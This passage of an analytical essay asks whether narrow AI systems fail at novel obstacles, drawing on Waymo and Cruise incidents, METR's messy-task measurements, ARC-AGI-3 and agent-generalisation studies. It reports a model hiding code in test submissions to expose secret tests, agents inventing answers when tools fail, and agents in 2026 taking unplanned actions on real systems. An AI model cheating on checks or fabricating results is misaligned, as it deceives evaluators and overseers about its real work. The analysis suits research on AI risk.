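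Waymo had described the job in more detail in 2024. A worker can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, tell it which lane to take, or suggest a path. The worker doesn't drive the car, but may handle the only part of the journey that the software couldn't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale has one level for systems that do everything alone in certain circumstances and another for systems that rely on people for critical decisions. The taxi could belong on either, depending on how often it needs a worker's answer to finish its journey.

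### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, schools in Atlanta and Austin reported that Waymo cars were driving past buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo said it had found the fault and updated its software by 17 November, but the Austin school district told CBS News it had given the company its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. The district said Waymo had refused its request to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, which for a driverless fleet mostly means changing the software.

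According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus on 12 January 2026 with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped before any other vehicle did and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and another who had been behind the Waymo car followed it. Nobody was hurt.

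The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence of events doesn't fit well with the description of remote advice as one input among several. The software had correctly stopped, then committed a violation by moving off after a person gave it the wrong answer.

The fix may not have worked either. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the incidents had happened after the date by which Waymo said it had repaired every car. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Koopman, Kane and Black's warning about failed repairs applies even to a situation as well known as a stopped school bus.

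### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and stationary taxis added to the congestion.

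*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a later hearing cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A video shown at the hearing included fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had told the state utilities commission in January that its stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo and the city now agree that companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority.

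Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. An invented example shows how quickly remote assistance can run short of staff. Suppose that 1,000 taxis each need help once in 50 hours and that each request takes three minutes to answer. The company receives 20 requests an hour, which one person can just handle. If a power cut makes every taxi need help once every half hour, the company receives 2,000 requests an hour and needs 100 people. Remote assistance is cheap because cars usually need help at different times, so it's least dependable when one event affects all of them.

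The stops were only partly safe. A stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, but it can delay an ambulance, and in San Francisco some stalled taxis blocked other taxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

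### Floods and closed freeways

Driverless cars have shown both too little and too much caution around floodwater. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit and was swept away. NHTSA found that on faster roads, the software could slow a car for standing water but then let it drive in. *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and that it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent repair. These changes shrank the operating domain to keep the cars away from a problem they couldn't yet solve. A few weeks later, a Waymo car held up traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away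 by Texas floodwaters*) that human drivers in the next lane were getting through without trouble.

The rule "stop if unsure" would have saved the first car, but it needlessly held up the second. To do well in both places, a car has to judge how deep the water is, or at least notice when other cars are crossing safely.

Waymo has had more lasting trouble on freeways. It started carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and paused in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction sites. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Engadget, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor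 Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (The Straits Times). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also suspended freeway driving in other states.

Almost all of this was foreseeable. Engineers know about school buses, power cuts, floods and roadworks. Waymo had written a rule for dark traffic lights, and it had issued a recall over construction zones but still hadn't solved that problem five months later. In Chollet's terms, some details of these situations may have been new to the system, but the situations weren't new to its developers. The record is therefore stronger evidence that specialised systems struggle with uncommon situations than that they fail at things nobody thought of.

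### When the car's response causes the harm

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 came closer to a truly unforeseen situation. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was then one of Waymo's main rivals. It braked but struck her, then stopped. It then moved off towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had tried to get out of the traffic.

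Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but the software did it after an unfamiliar kind of crash. Staying put would have caused less harm, and the car could have done that without understanding what had happened. The software wrongly treated the crash as a familiar kind, so it failed Koopman's requirement that a car detect when it is in a strange situation.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors closed the taxi business in December 2024.

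The argument about obstacles depends on a narrow system getting stuck before it does serious damage. In the Cruise case, the car did the damage because it failed to recognise an obstacle and kept going. A defender can reply, as before, that an accident is not a course of action. That reply is weaker here than for an ordinary collision, because the car dragged the woman during a manoeuvre its software had selected without human direction. A better defence is that the car had no aim that injuring people would serve, so it would not have persisted if someone had blocked it. But the argument then covers only harms that require persistence, and a narrow system can still injure people in situations it cannot handle.

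Every car in a driverless fleet may have the same fault, whereas human drivers make their own mistakes. Regulators estimated that all 3,791 vehicles in the flood recall had the defect. If the conditions that trigger such a fault occurred across a whole city, many cars could have such accidents on the same afternoon.

### Did the cars manage without general competence?

On one reading, this history is strong evidence against the argument. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), in traffic full of people who do unexpected things. The driving software can't write a letter or plan a holiday. Waymo also carried paying passengers for years before Google released Gemini, the general-purpose model that Waymo has since used in training. A specialised system can evidently act in open surroundings for a long time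 without getting stuck very often.

The evidence can also be read the opposite way, because the cars have had a lot of help. People chose and mapped the streets, and remote staff answer the cars' requests for guidance. When a fault appears, engineers repair it or managers take the cars off the affected roads. The company therefore does much of the adapting, even though the taxi may do all of the driving. A narrow system acting on its own would not have this help, and the freeway episode suggests that repairs can take months even with it.

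Waymo has also started to use more general models. Its early software relied on many specialised programs, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green. Waymo has gradually replaced these with fewer, larger models. One is a vision-language model, trained using Gemini, which interprets images using knowledge learned partly from text. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that only looks for free space might drive past, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo says such models help in situations "far outside" the car's standard training data.

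Waymo is adding models with broad knowledge to deal with rare scenes, which seems to support the argument. But the company says these models are too slow to control a car in real time and have a poor sense of space, so they only supply hints to the faster system that does the driving. It gives examples of what the hints can do, but no measurement of how much they improve performance. In one example, a police officer directs traffic by hand at the site of a collision. In November 2026, three months after publishing that example, Waymo filed a recall concerning junctions where people direct the traffic, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a page on The Machine Record, a site that tracks such cases.

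Broad knowledge doesn't make the taxi a general system either, because it can use what Gemini learned about fire only to drive. It is similar to Chollet's coffee-making robot, which can adapt within one domain and is useless elsewhere. Tesla and the start-ups Wayve and Waabi are going further, with single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands and that, they say, can reason in a humanlike way. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, objected that even the best AI models still make things up and that a car can't start again after a mistake. Axios noted in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record.

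On balance, the evidence suggests that a narrow system can work in the open world, but it doesn't show how well one would do without people's help. Driving is also an unusually favorable setting, because other road users mostly try to avoid collisions and nobody keeps changing the streets to make the cars fail.

### The cost of failure

Driving is also much harder than many harmful tasks because it has to be done far more reliably. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers in its cities have about one crash with a serious or fatal injury in every 4.8 million miles, or about a one-in-a-million chance on a five-mile trip. To match them, a driverless taxi has to complete 99.9999% of such trips without such a crash, which is six of Karpathy's nines. Waymo's own rate of roughly one such crash in 90 million miles amounts to seven.

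Someone sending fraudulent messages may make money even if only one in a thousand succeeds, a success rate that would be absurd for a taxi. Most failures also don't hurt the fraudster, because nobody recalls the software or withdraws a permit when a message arrives garbled or the recipient deletes it. An attacker who gets only one chance at a well-guarded target needs much greater reliability, but still less than a taxi company, which has to repeat its success half a million times a week.

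The long delay between the first self-driving demonstrations and a working taxi service is weak evidence that dangerous narrow systems are far off. Much of that time went into making failures extremely rare, but a system built to do harm may be dangerous even if it fails nine times out of ten.

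## What do METR's measurements of messy tasks show?

Driverless cars rely on remote staff, mapped streets and repair teams, so their record doesn't show how well a system copes alone. METR's tests come closer to showing this, because an agent gets written instructions and a computer, then succeeds or fails without human help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) also measures how much worse agents do on "messy" tasks, which have features of real work such as unclear goals, scarce resources or changing surroundings. Another of these features is an unfamiliar situation, so the study seems to test the argument's second premise, that narrow systems fail at obstacles outside their training.

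### Predicting success from length

The tasks are the ones whose results Ord reanalysed. One asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and then fitted a curve to each agent's results. One way to write the curve is

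chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the time people need for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, β is about 1. The curve therefore gives the model a 33% chance on a two-hour task and an 11% chance on an eight-hour one.

How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to its difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This fits Zhao's suggestion that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Messiness might explain some of the difference.

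On the tracking page, METR also explains that it would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A short horizon therefore wouldn't rule out harm done by repeating a short task many times, such as sending a fraudulent message to a million addresses.

A long horizon does not require general competence either. In a 2025 essay, the research organisation Epoch AI cited Tamay Besiroglu's rough calculation of what METR's method would have shown if the tasks had been chess. Chess programs of the early 1990s, which could do nothing except play chess, would have had horizons of hours or days. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human thinking time, but it shows how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks.

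### The sixteen factors

Kwa and colleagues read records of failed attempts and noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use a programming interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error.

The researchers then listed 16 features they thought would distinguish real work from their tests and affect how well agents did. The table groups these features by the kind of trouble they cause.

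| Kind of trouble | Factors |
|---|---|
| Mistakes are costly | The task depends on a limited resource that the agent can't easily replenish; the agent can't easily return to the starting state; a person could easily make an irreversible mistake |
| The surroundings are active | They change even if the agent does nothing; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused; opponents exploit weak play; the agent must coordinate with others or run several processes at once |
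| Success is hard to define or check | Scoring isn't fully automatic; the agent has to guess some of the scoring criteria; a solution could meet the stated conditions and still be useless; the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer |
| The agent must learn or change | It has to find information it couldn't know beforehand; it has to modify itself or make a new tool; it has to improve its own general performance |
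| The task is realistic or unusual | It comes from real life, and nobody has simplified it; it involves a novel situation |

Each factor adds one point to a task's messiness score, which can run from 0 to 16. Two METR contractors and one researcher labelled the tasks. Some labels required fine judgement. For the factor about irreversible mistakes, for instance, they had to decide whether someone fairly weak in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the highest score they could reach during the first half of the work.

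The factor closest to the argument is "novel situation". A task has this factor if "some kind of unusual constraint, or unusual property" is a significant source of its difficulty and the task would be "significantly easier or more rote" without it.

This differs from a novel obstacle in several ways. The instructions may state the unusual constraint at the start, so nothing unexpected has to happen during the task. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the situation resembles anything in a model's training. And a situation has to make the task harder to count as novel, which excludes unfamiliar things that cause little trouble, such as a strange error message that goes away if the agent waits a minute. The factor therefore can't show how often unfamiliar situations are harmless.

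### The cost of mess

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so a simple comparison of success rates would mix the two effects. To separate them, Kwa and colleagues calculated each task's excess success rate:

excess success = observed success rate − success rate predicted from the task's length

If an agent is expected to succeed at 33% of its attempts at a two-hour task but succeeds at only 20%, its excess success is −13 percentage points. METR fitted a straight line to excess success against messiness, and success fell by roughly 8.1 percentage points for each additional point of messiness. A task with a messiness score of 6 would therefore have a success rate about 24 points lower than a task of the same length with a score of 3.

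This is a large effect, but the tasks varied widely around the line. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success (R² = 0.251). The score also gives every factor equal weight, so two tasks may both score 4 with no factors in common, and the slope doesn't show which factors lowered success.

The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task of average messiness. Extending the line gives it a 3% chance on a task of the same length with a score of 9, and an impossible minus 46% with a score of 15. An S-shaped curve with the same slope at 50% would give 13% and 2% instead. Both calculations are guesses, because the study contains no tasks that messy.

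Some of the factors that would raise a task's score to 15 are also rare or missing in the data. All the tasks had automatic scoring of some kind, and none required the agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents, although five involved writing code that could withstand an adversary. The slope therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of opponents, who matter greatly in an attack on a defended target.

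Kwa and colleagues also warn that they selected the messiness factors partly "adversarially" against the models of the time. They included only features they expected to make tasks harder, and they had already seen what gave the agents trouble. The link between messiness and failure may therefore look stronger than it is, and they expected the score to be less useful for models released much earlier or later.

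METR also tried making a single task messier. The original asked a question about "the AR report" and left the agent to find the answer in a collection of folders. For the messier version, METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes on the messier version and 24 on the original. But OpenAI's o1 model succeeded 50% of the time on the messier version and only 34% on the original. In the original, it often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. When the question didn't name the report, it searched more widely.

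There were only about a hundred runs in total, so if they were split roughly equally, chance could explain o1's apparent improvement. Still, the records show that a clue that helps people misled the model, so tasks designed around what people find difficult may not include the obstacles that stop an AI.

### Should the messier half be the headline?

METR's best-known graph shows time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the online publication Transformer, Witkin argues that a less famous graph deserved the attention. It shows success rates on the messier half of the tasks, where no model exceeded 30%. METR itself had described messiness as a way to capture differences between its tests and hard real-world work, so Witkin sees a strong case for treating performance on this more realistic half as the main result.

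This is a fair objection to reading a one-hour horizon as the ability to do an hour of ordinary office work. But the messier half also contains more long tasks, which probably explains part of the low figure. Kwa and colleagues also compared only tasks of less than an hour, and found that success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Agents must therefore have succeeded on at least 40% of the short, messier tasks by the end of that period.

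Kwa and colleagues found no sign of slower progress or a plateau on the messier tasks, which is evidence against the suggestion that agents were improving only at tidy work. But Witkin's complaint is about the level of performance, and agents can improve at the same rate on both kinds of task while remaining much worse at the messy ones. Both measures matter to the argument about obstacles, because the level determines what an agent can do now and the trend suggests how long its weakness with messy work will last.

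Witkin also estimates that about a third of the task families he could check in the largest set have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. If these tasks were also tidier than average, memorization would have raised success on tidy tasks and exaggerated how much messiness lowers success.

He also objects that METR had only about three human timings per task and paid people by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although METR also offered bonuses for speed. In a separate comparison, METR's own engineers fixed problems in their software 5 to 18 times faster than contractors who didn't know it. If contractors lose the most time on messy tasks, the curve predicts too little success for agents on those tasks, and the study understates how much messiness lowers agents' success. These errors would bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody has measured the size of either.

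Witkin's criticism is a good reason not to treat 8.1 points as a precise measure of how much messiness lowers success rates. But his claim that the data can't support any meaningful conclusions goes too far for the comparison between the two halves, since slow timings alone wouldn't make agents succeed more often from one year to the next.

### When working code isn't enough

In August 2025, METR tested agents on real work instead of scoring test tasks for realism. Its *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests that the human author had written to check the code.

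The agent's work passed those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one submission for each of 15 tasks, checking everything a maintainer would care about. None could be added to the project without changes. The four submissions that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

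The 38% figure is close to the roughly 43% chance of success that the curve from METR's earlier tests predicts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a 1.3-hour task. Taking the tasks from real work therefore didn't make the central programming problem noticeably harder, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

The agent failed mostly on the work surrounding the central problem. All four submissions that passed the human author's tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. These are ordinary requirements in a mature project, not novel obstacles, and the agent could have found examples in the existing code. It failed because it had to meet several familiar standards at once, and the human author's tests checked only one of them.

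METR notes that a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) might have produced better results, and that many software projects have lower standards. Lower standards would be enough for many attackers, since a program can steal passwords without good documentation.

Kwa and colleagues had seen a similar weakness when models worked on METR's own code. A maintainer took less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but models failed this task in all 30 attempts. The models generally knew the relevant tools and techniques, which the human contractors often had to look up, but they didn't seem to understand how the pieces of the project fitted together.

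### Newer models and harder tasks

The models in the graph Witkin cites are well out of date. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded on 94% of METR's tasks that take people between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. Even if only a quarter of those tasks were messy and all the failures were among them, it would have succeeded on at least 76% of the messy ones. A 30% ceiling therefore no longer describes what agents can do on short, messy tasks like these.

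Time horizons have since become hard to measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and says only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some attempts, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considered none of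 these figures robust.

The horizon of 11.3 hours counts cheating as failure, which is appropriate for measuring honest work. But cheating is also a way round an obstacle, and outside a test an attacker might want the model to do it. The figure therefore understates the model's ability to reach a result by any available route, although the cheating attempts don't show that it could have done the same in a real computer network.

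In another 2026 analysis, a researcher also studied which features make METR's tasks hard for AI. They had GPT-5.4 enter each task's computer environment and judge about 25 features, including whether the task resembled a model's likely training and whether it required a new idea. They then compared these judgements with the excess success of two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex).

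The results showed almost no pattern. Three features that the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small effects, one of them opposite to the expected direction. The only feature in the wider set with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

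This slightly supports the idea that novelty matters, and the researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others. The test may have been too weak to show why. All the tasks were automatically scored software tasks, and the yes-or-no judgements were crude. These models also succeed at most of the shorter tasks, which leaves few failures to explain. But a strong and general effect of novelty should have been easier to find, and Kwa and colleagues had expected their messiness score to work less well for later models.

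Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that data from OpenAI and Google still show much shorter horizons on the companies' messier, real work than METR's graph suggests. He says the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. These data come from real use, but the companies chose what to measure and publish, and research at an AI company is only one kind of messy work.

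METR has now added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on work that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

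These tasks require judgement, and a computer can't check the answers. Designing a good test may also take new ideas, but scoring an argument can be familiar and still hard to do well. Poor feedback therefore explains the failures at least as well as novelty does. Newsroom America notes that developers have improved models at coding and maths by training them on answers that a computer can check, which is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm.

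### Every model was a general one

The argument requires messiness to reduce the success of narrow systems more than that of general ones. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that messiness made general-purpose language models less successful, but they didn't give the same tasks to a specialised system, so they couldn't compare the two.

Suppose a general model succeeds at 60% of tidy tasks and 40% of messy ones. A specialised program that also succeeds at 60% of the tidy tasks might succeed at only 10% of the messy ones, which would support the argument. But it might succeed at 50% of them, perhaps because its training had covered that particular kind of mess. METR's measurements are compatible with both outcomes.

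Even a steeper fall for the specialised program wouldn't necessarily show that novelty was responsible. Novelty is only one of the 16 factors, and a task can score 8 without it. For example, a program can fail a messy task by wasting a limited supply of guesses, without meeting anything new. To isolate novelty, researchers would have to change how familiar a task is while keeping its length, feedback and scoring the same.

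The study does contain one useful comparison between more and less capable general models. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, such as a faulty command. o1 failed this way only twice, although half of its failures came from giving up too early. o1's failures were also on harder tasks, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

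So GPT-4's broad skills were often not enough to get it past errors that called for a different approach, which fits Chollet's distinction between having skills and acquiring them. The improvement in o1 seems to have come partly from responding better to failure. In principle, developers could give a specialised system that ability too, without teaching it unrelated skills such as writing letters or planning holidays.

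## Do general systems handle the unexpected better than specialised ones?

The argument's second premise is that narrow systems fail at obstacles outside their training. Testing it requires giving specialised and general systems the same obstacles, which METR's tests did not do.

### New to the system or new to its developers

Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, where a system handles situations that are new to it, from developer-aware generalisation, where the situations are new to its developers too.

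Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. The finished program has never processed any of these photographs, but a high score on them would reflect the engineer's work. A test of developer-aware generalisation therefore uses only photographs the engineer hasn't seen.

Chollet points out that the distinction disappears if we count the developers as part of the system, for example by treating Waymo's cars and the engineers who repair them as one system. A system that acts with little human direction has to manage without such help.

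The lowest level of Chollet's scale covers programs that don't generalise at all, because they face no uncertainty. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation never meets an unfamiliar position, and a correct sorting algorithm works on every list of numbers. Both are as narrow as a system can be, yet neither gets stuck, so premise 2 matters only where the surroundings can produce something new.

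Testing a system on many different tasks doesn't show how it handles the unexpected if its developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare it for each one. The tasks have to be kept secret from the developers as well as the system.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed a set of simple video games for this purpose and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

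Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the designers gave the private ones largely different rules. They left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that knowledge of the world would help little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

A completed level earns a score that depends on how many actions it took:

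level score = (h/a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used, with a cap for very efficient play. If people need 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total, so an AI that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

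When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in ARC Prize's revised figures. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the scoring rule, a model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest.

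### Why Astra has two scores

The two conditions differ in what the model can remember. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame of the game and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model has to write down any information it will need in later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense the history when it grows too long.

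Better memory made far more difference than longer thinking. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

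Earlier models therefore scored low partly because they forgot their earlier work. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

Keeping a record of one's reasoning is useful in almost any long task, but help that people design for particular games is less dependable. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. An entrant in the foundation's 2026 competition also found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score,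 according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*.

A general system can also write specialised software when it needs it, as Astra did when it could run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

### From the games to the open world

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a general model can now work out unfamiliar rules by experiment, but weaker evidence about how it would handle obstacles in the real world. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing happens until the player makes a move. ARC Prize itself says that they lack the real world's complexity and open-endedness. Real obstacles also often require knowledge that the games don't, such as experience of suppliers or contracts, so the games test only one part of general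 competence, the ability to work things out.

We also can't be sure how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar artificial games, and a high score would then partly reflect that training. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

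Outside games, general agents under test in 2026 took actions against real computer systems that nobody had planned.

### What specialised agents lose

ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with people, so it doesn't show how much a specialised system's performance drops when conditions change. Researchers have studied this by training small language models as agents.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each version practised in one text-based setting (household chores, an online shop, or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes) and was then tested in the other two.

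| Practised on | Success at household chores | Success in the shop | Success at Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| Household chores | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| Online shop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Each version became much better at its own task, and most became worse at something else. After practising in the shop, the model lost more than half of its ability to do household chores. The paper also gives a lower figure, 10.8%, for the household version's performance in the shop. These losses fit the argument well if obstacles come from other domains, as when a rocket engineer's trouble with steel turns into a commercial dispute. But moving from shopping to housework replaces the whole task instead of interrupting a familiar one, as an obstacle does.

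The loss also depended on how the model was trained. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions it read during training. The Sokoban version's success rate in the shop then rose from 15.0% to 24.8%, and it learned Sokoban just as well.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, made smaller changes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to look up places and do calculations with software tools. Some versions learned by imitating worked examples and others by reinforcement learning. The researchers then renamed tools, changed what they did, or made them return errors.

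Reinforcement learning produced more adaptable agents than imitation did. When an error message included an instruction to use a different tool, the agents trained by reinforcement learning usually switched, whereas those trained by imitation often continued as if the original tool had worked. But both kinds did much worse when the tools had to run in the opposite order, even though the new order was in the instructions. Both also tended to make up an answer when a necessary tool had failed permanently.

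The results for the imitators include the general model they started from. When a familiar tool's description forbade its use, accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points for the starting model and 50.4 for the trained model. When the order of the tools changed, it fell by 8.5 points for the starting model and 28.0 for the trained model. Training had raised accuracy on the familiar tasks, so the trained model had more accuracy to lose, but training had also made it rely on habits that no longer worked.

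Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the training examples to include errors, renamed tools and impossible tasks. The loss from a forbidden tool shrank to 4.1 points and the loss from a reversed order to 9.8. But training on one kind of problem didn't always help with another. A version trained only on unexpected feedback did well at switching tools but still lost 27.0 points when the order changed.

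The model had not seen the exact changes in the final test, but they were not entirely unexpected to its developers, who had studied how earlier versions failed and designed the extra practice accordingly. The improvement therefore shows that developers can prepare a specialised agent for kinds of trouble they know about, which is a lower standard than coping with trouble nobody foresaw.

### Specialists and generalists on the same obstacles

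*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison that premise 2 needs. It tested 21 models, some specially trained to use tools and others general, on 199 short tasks that involved choosing and using a software tool. It then repeated the tasks with 22 kinds of trouble, including misspelt requests, duplicate tool names, misleading labels and temporary errors.

| Model | Kind | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
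|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL, 1.5 billion parameters | Trained for tool use | 70.4% | 43.2% |
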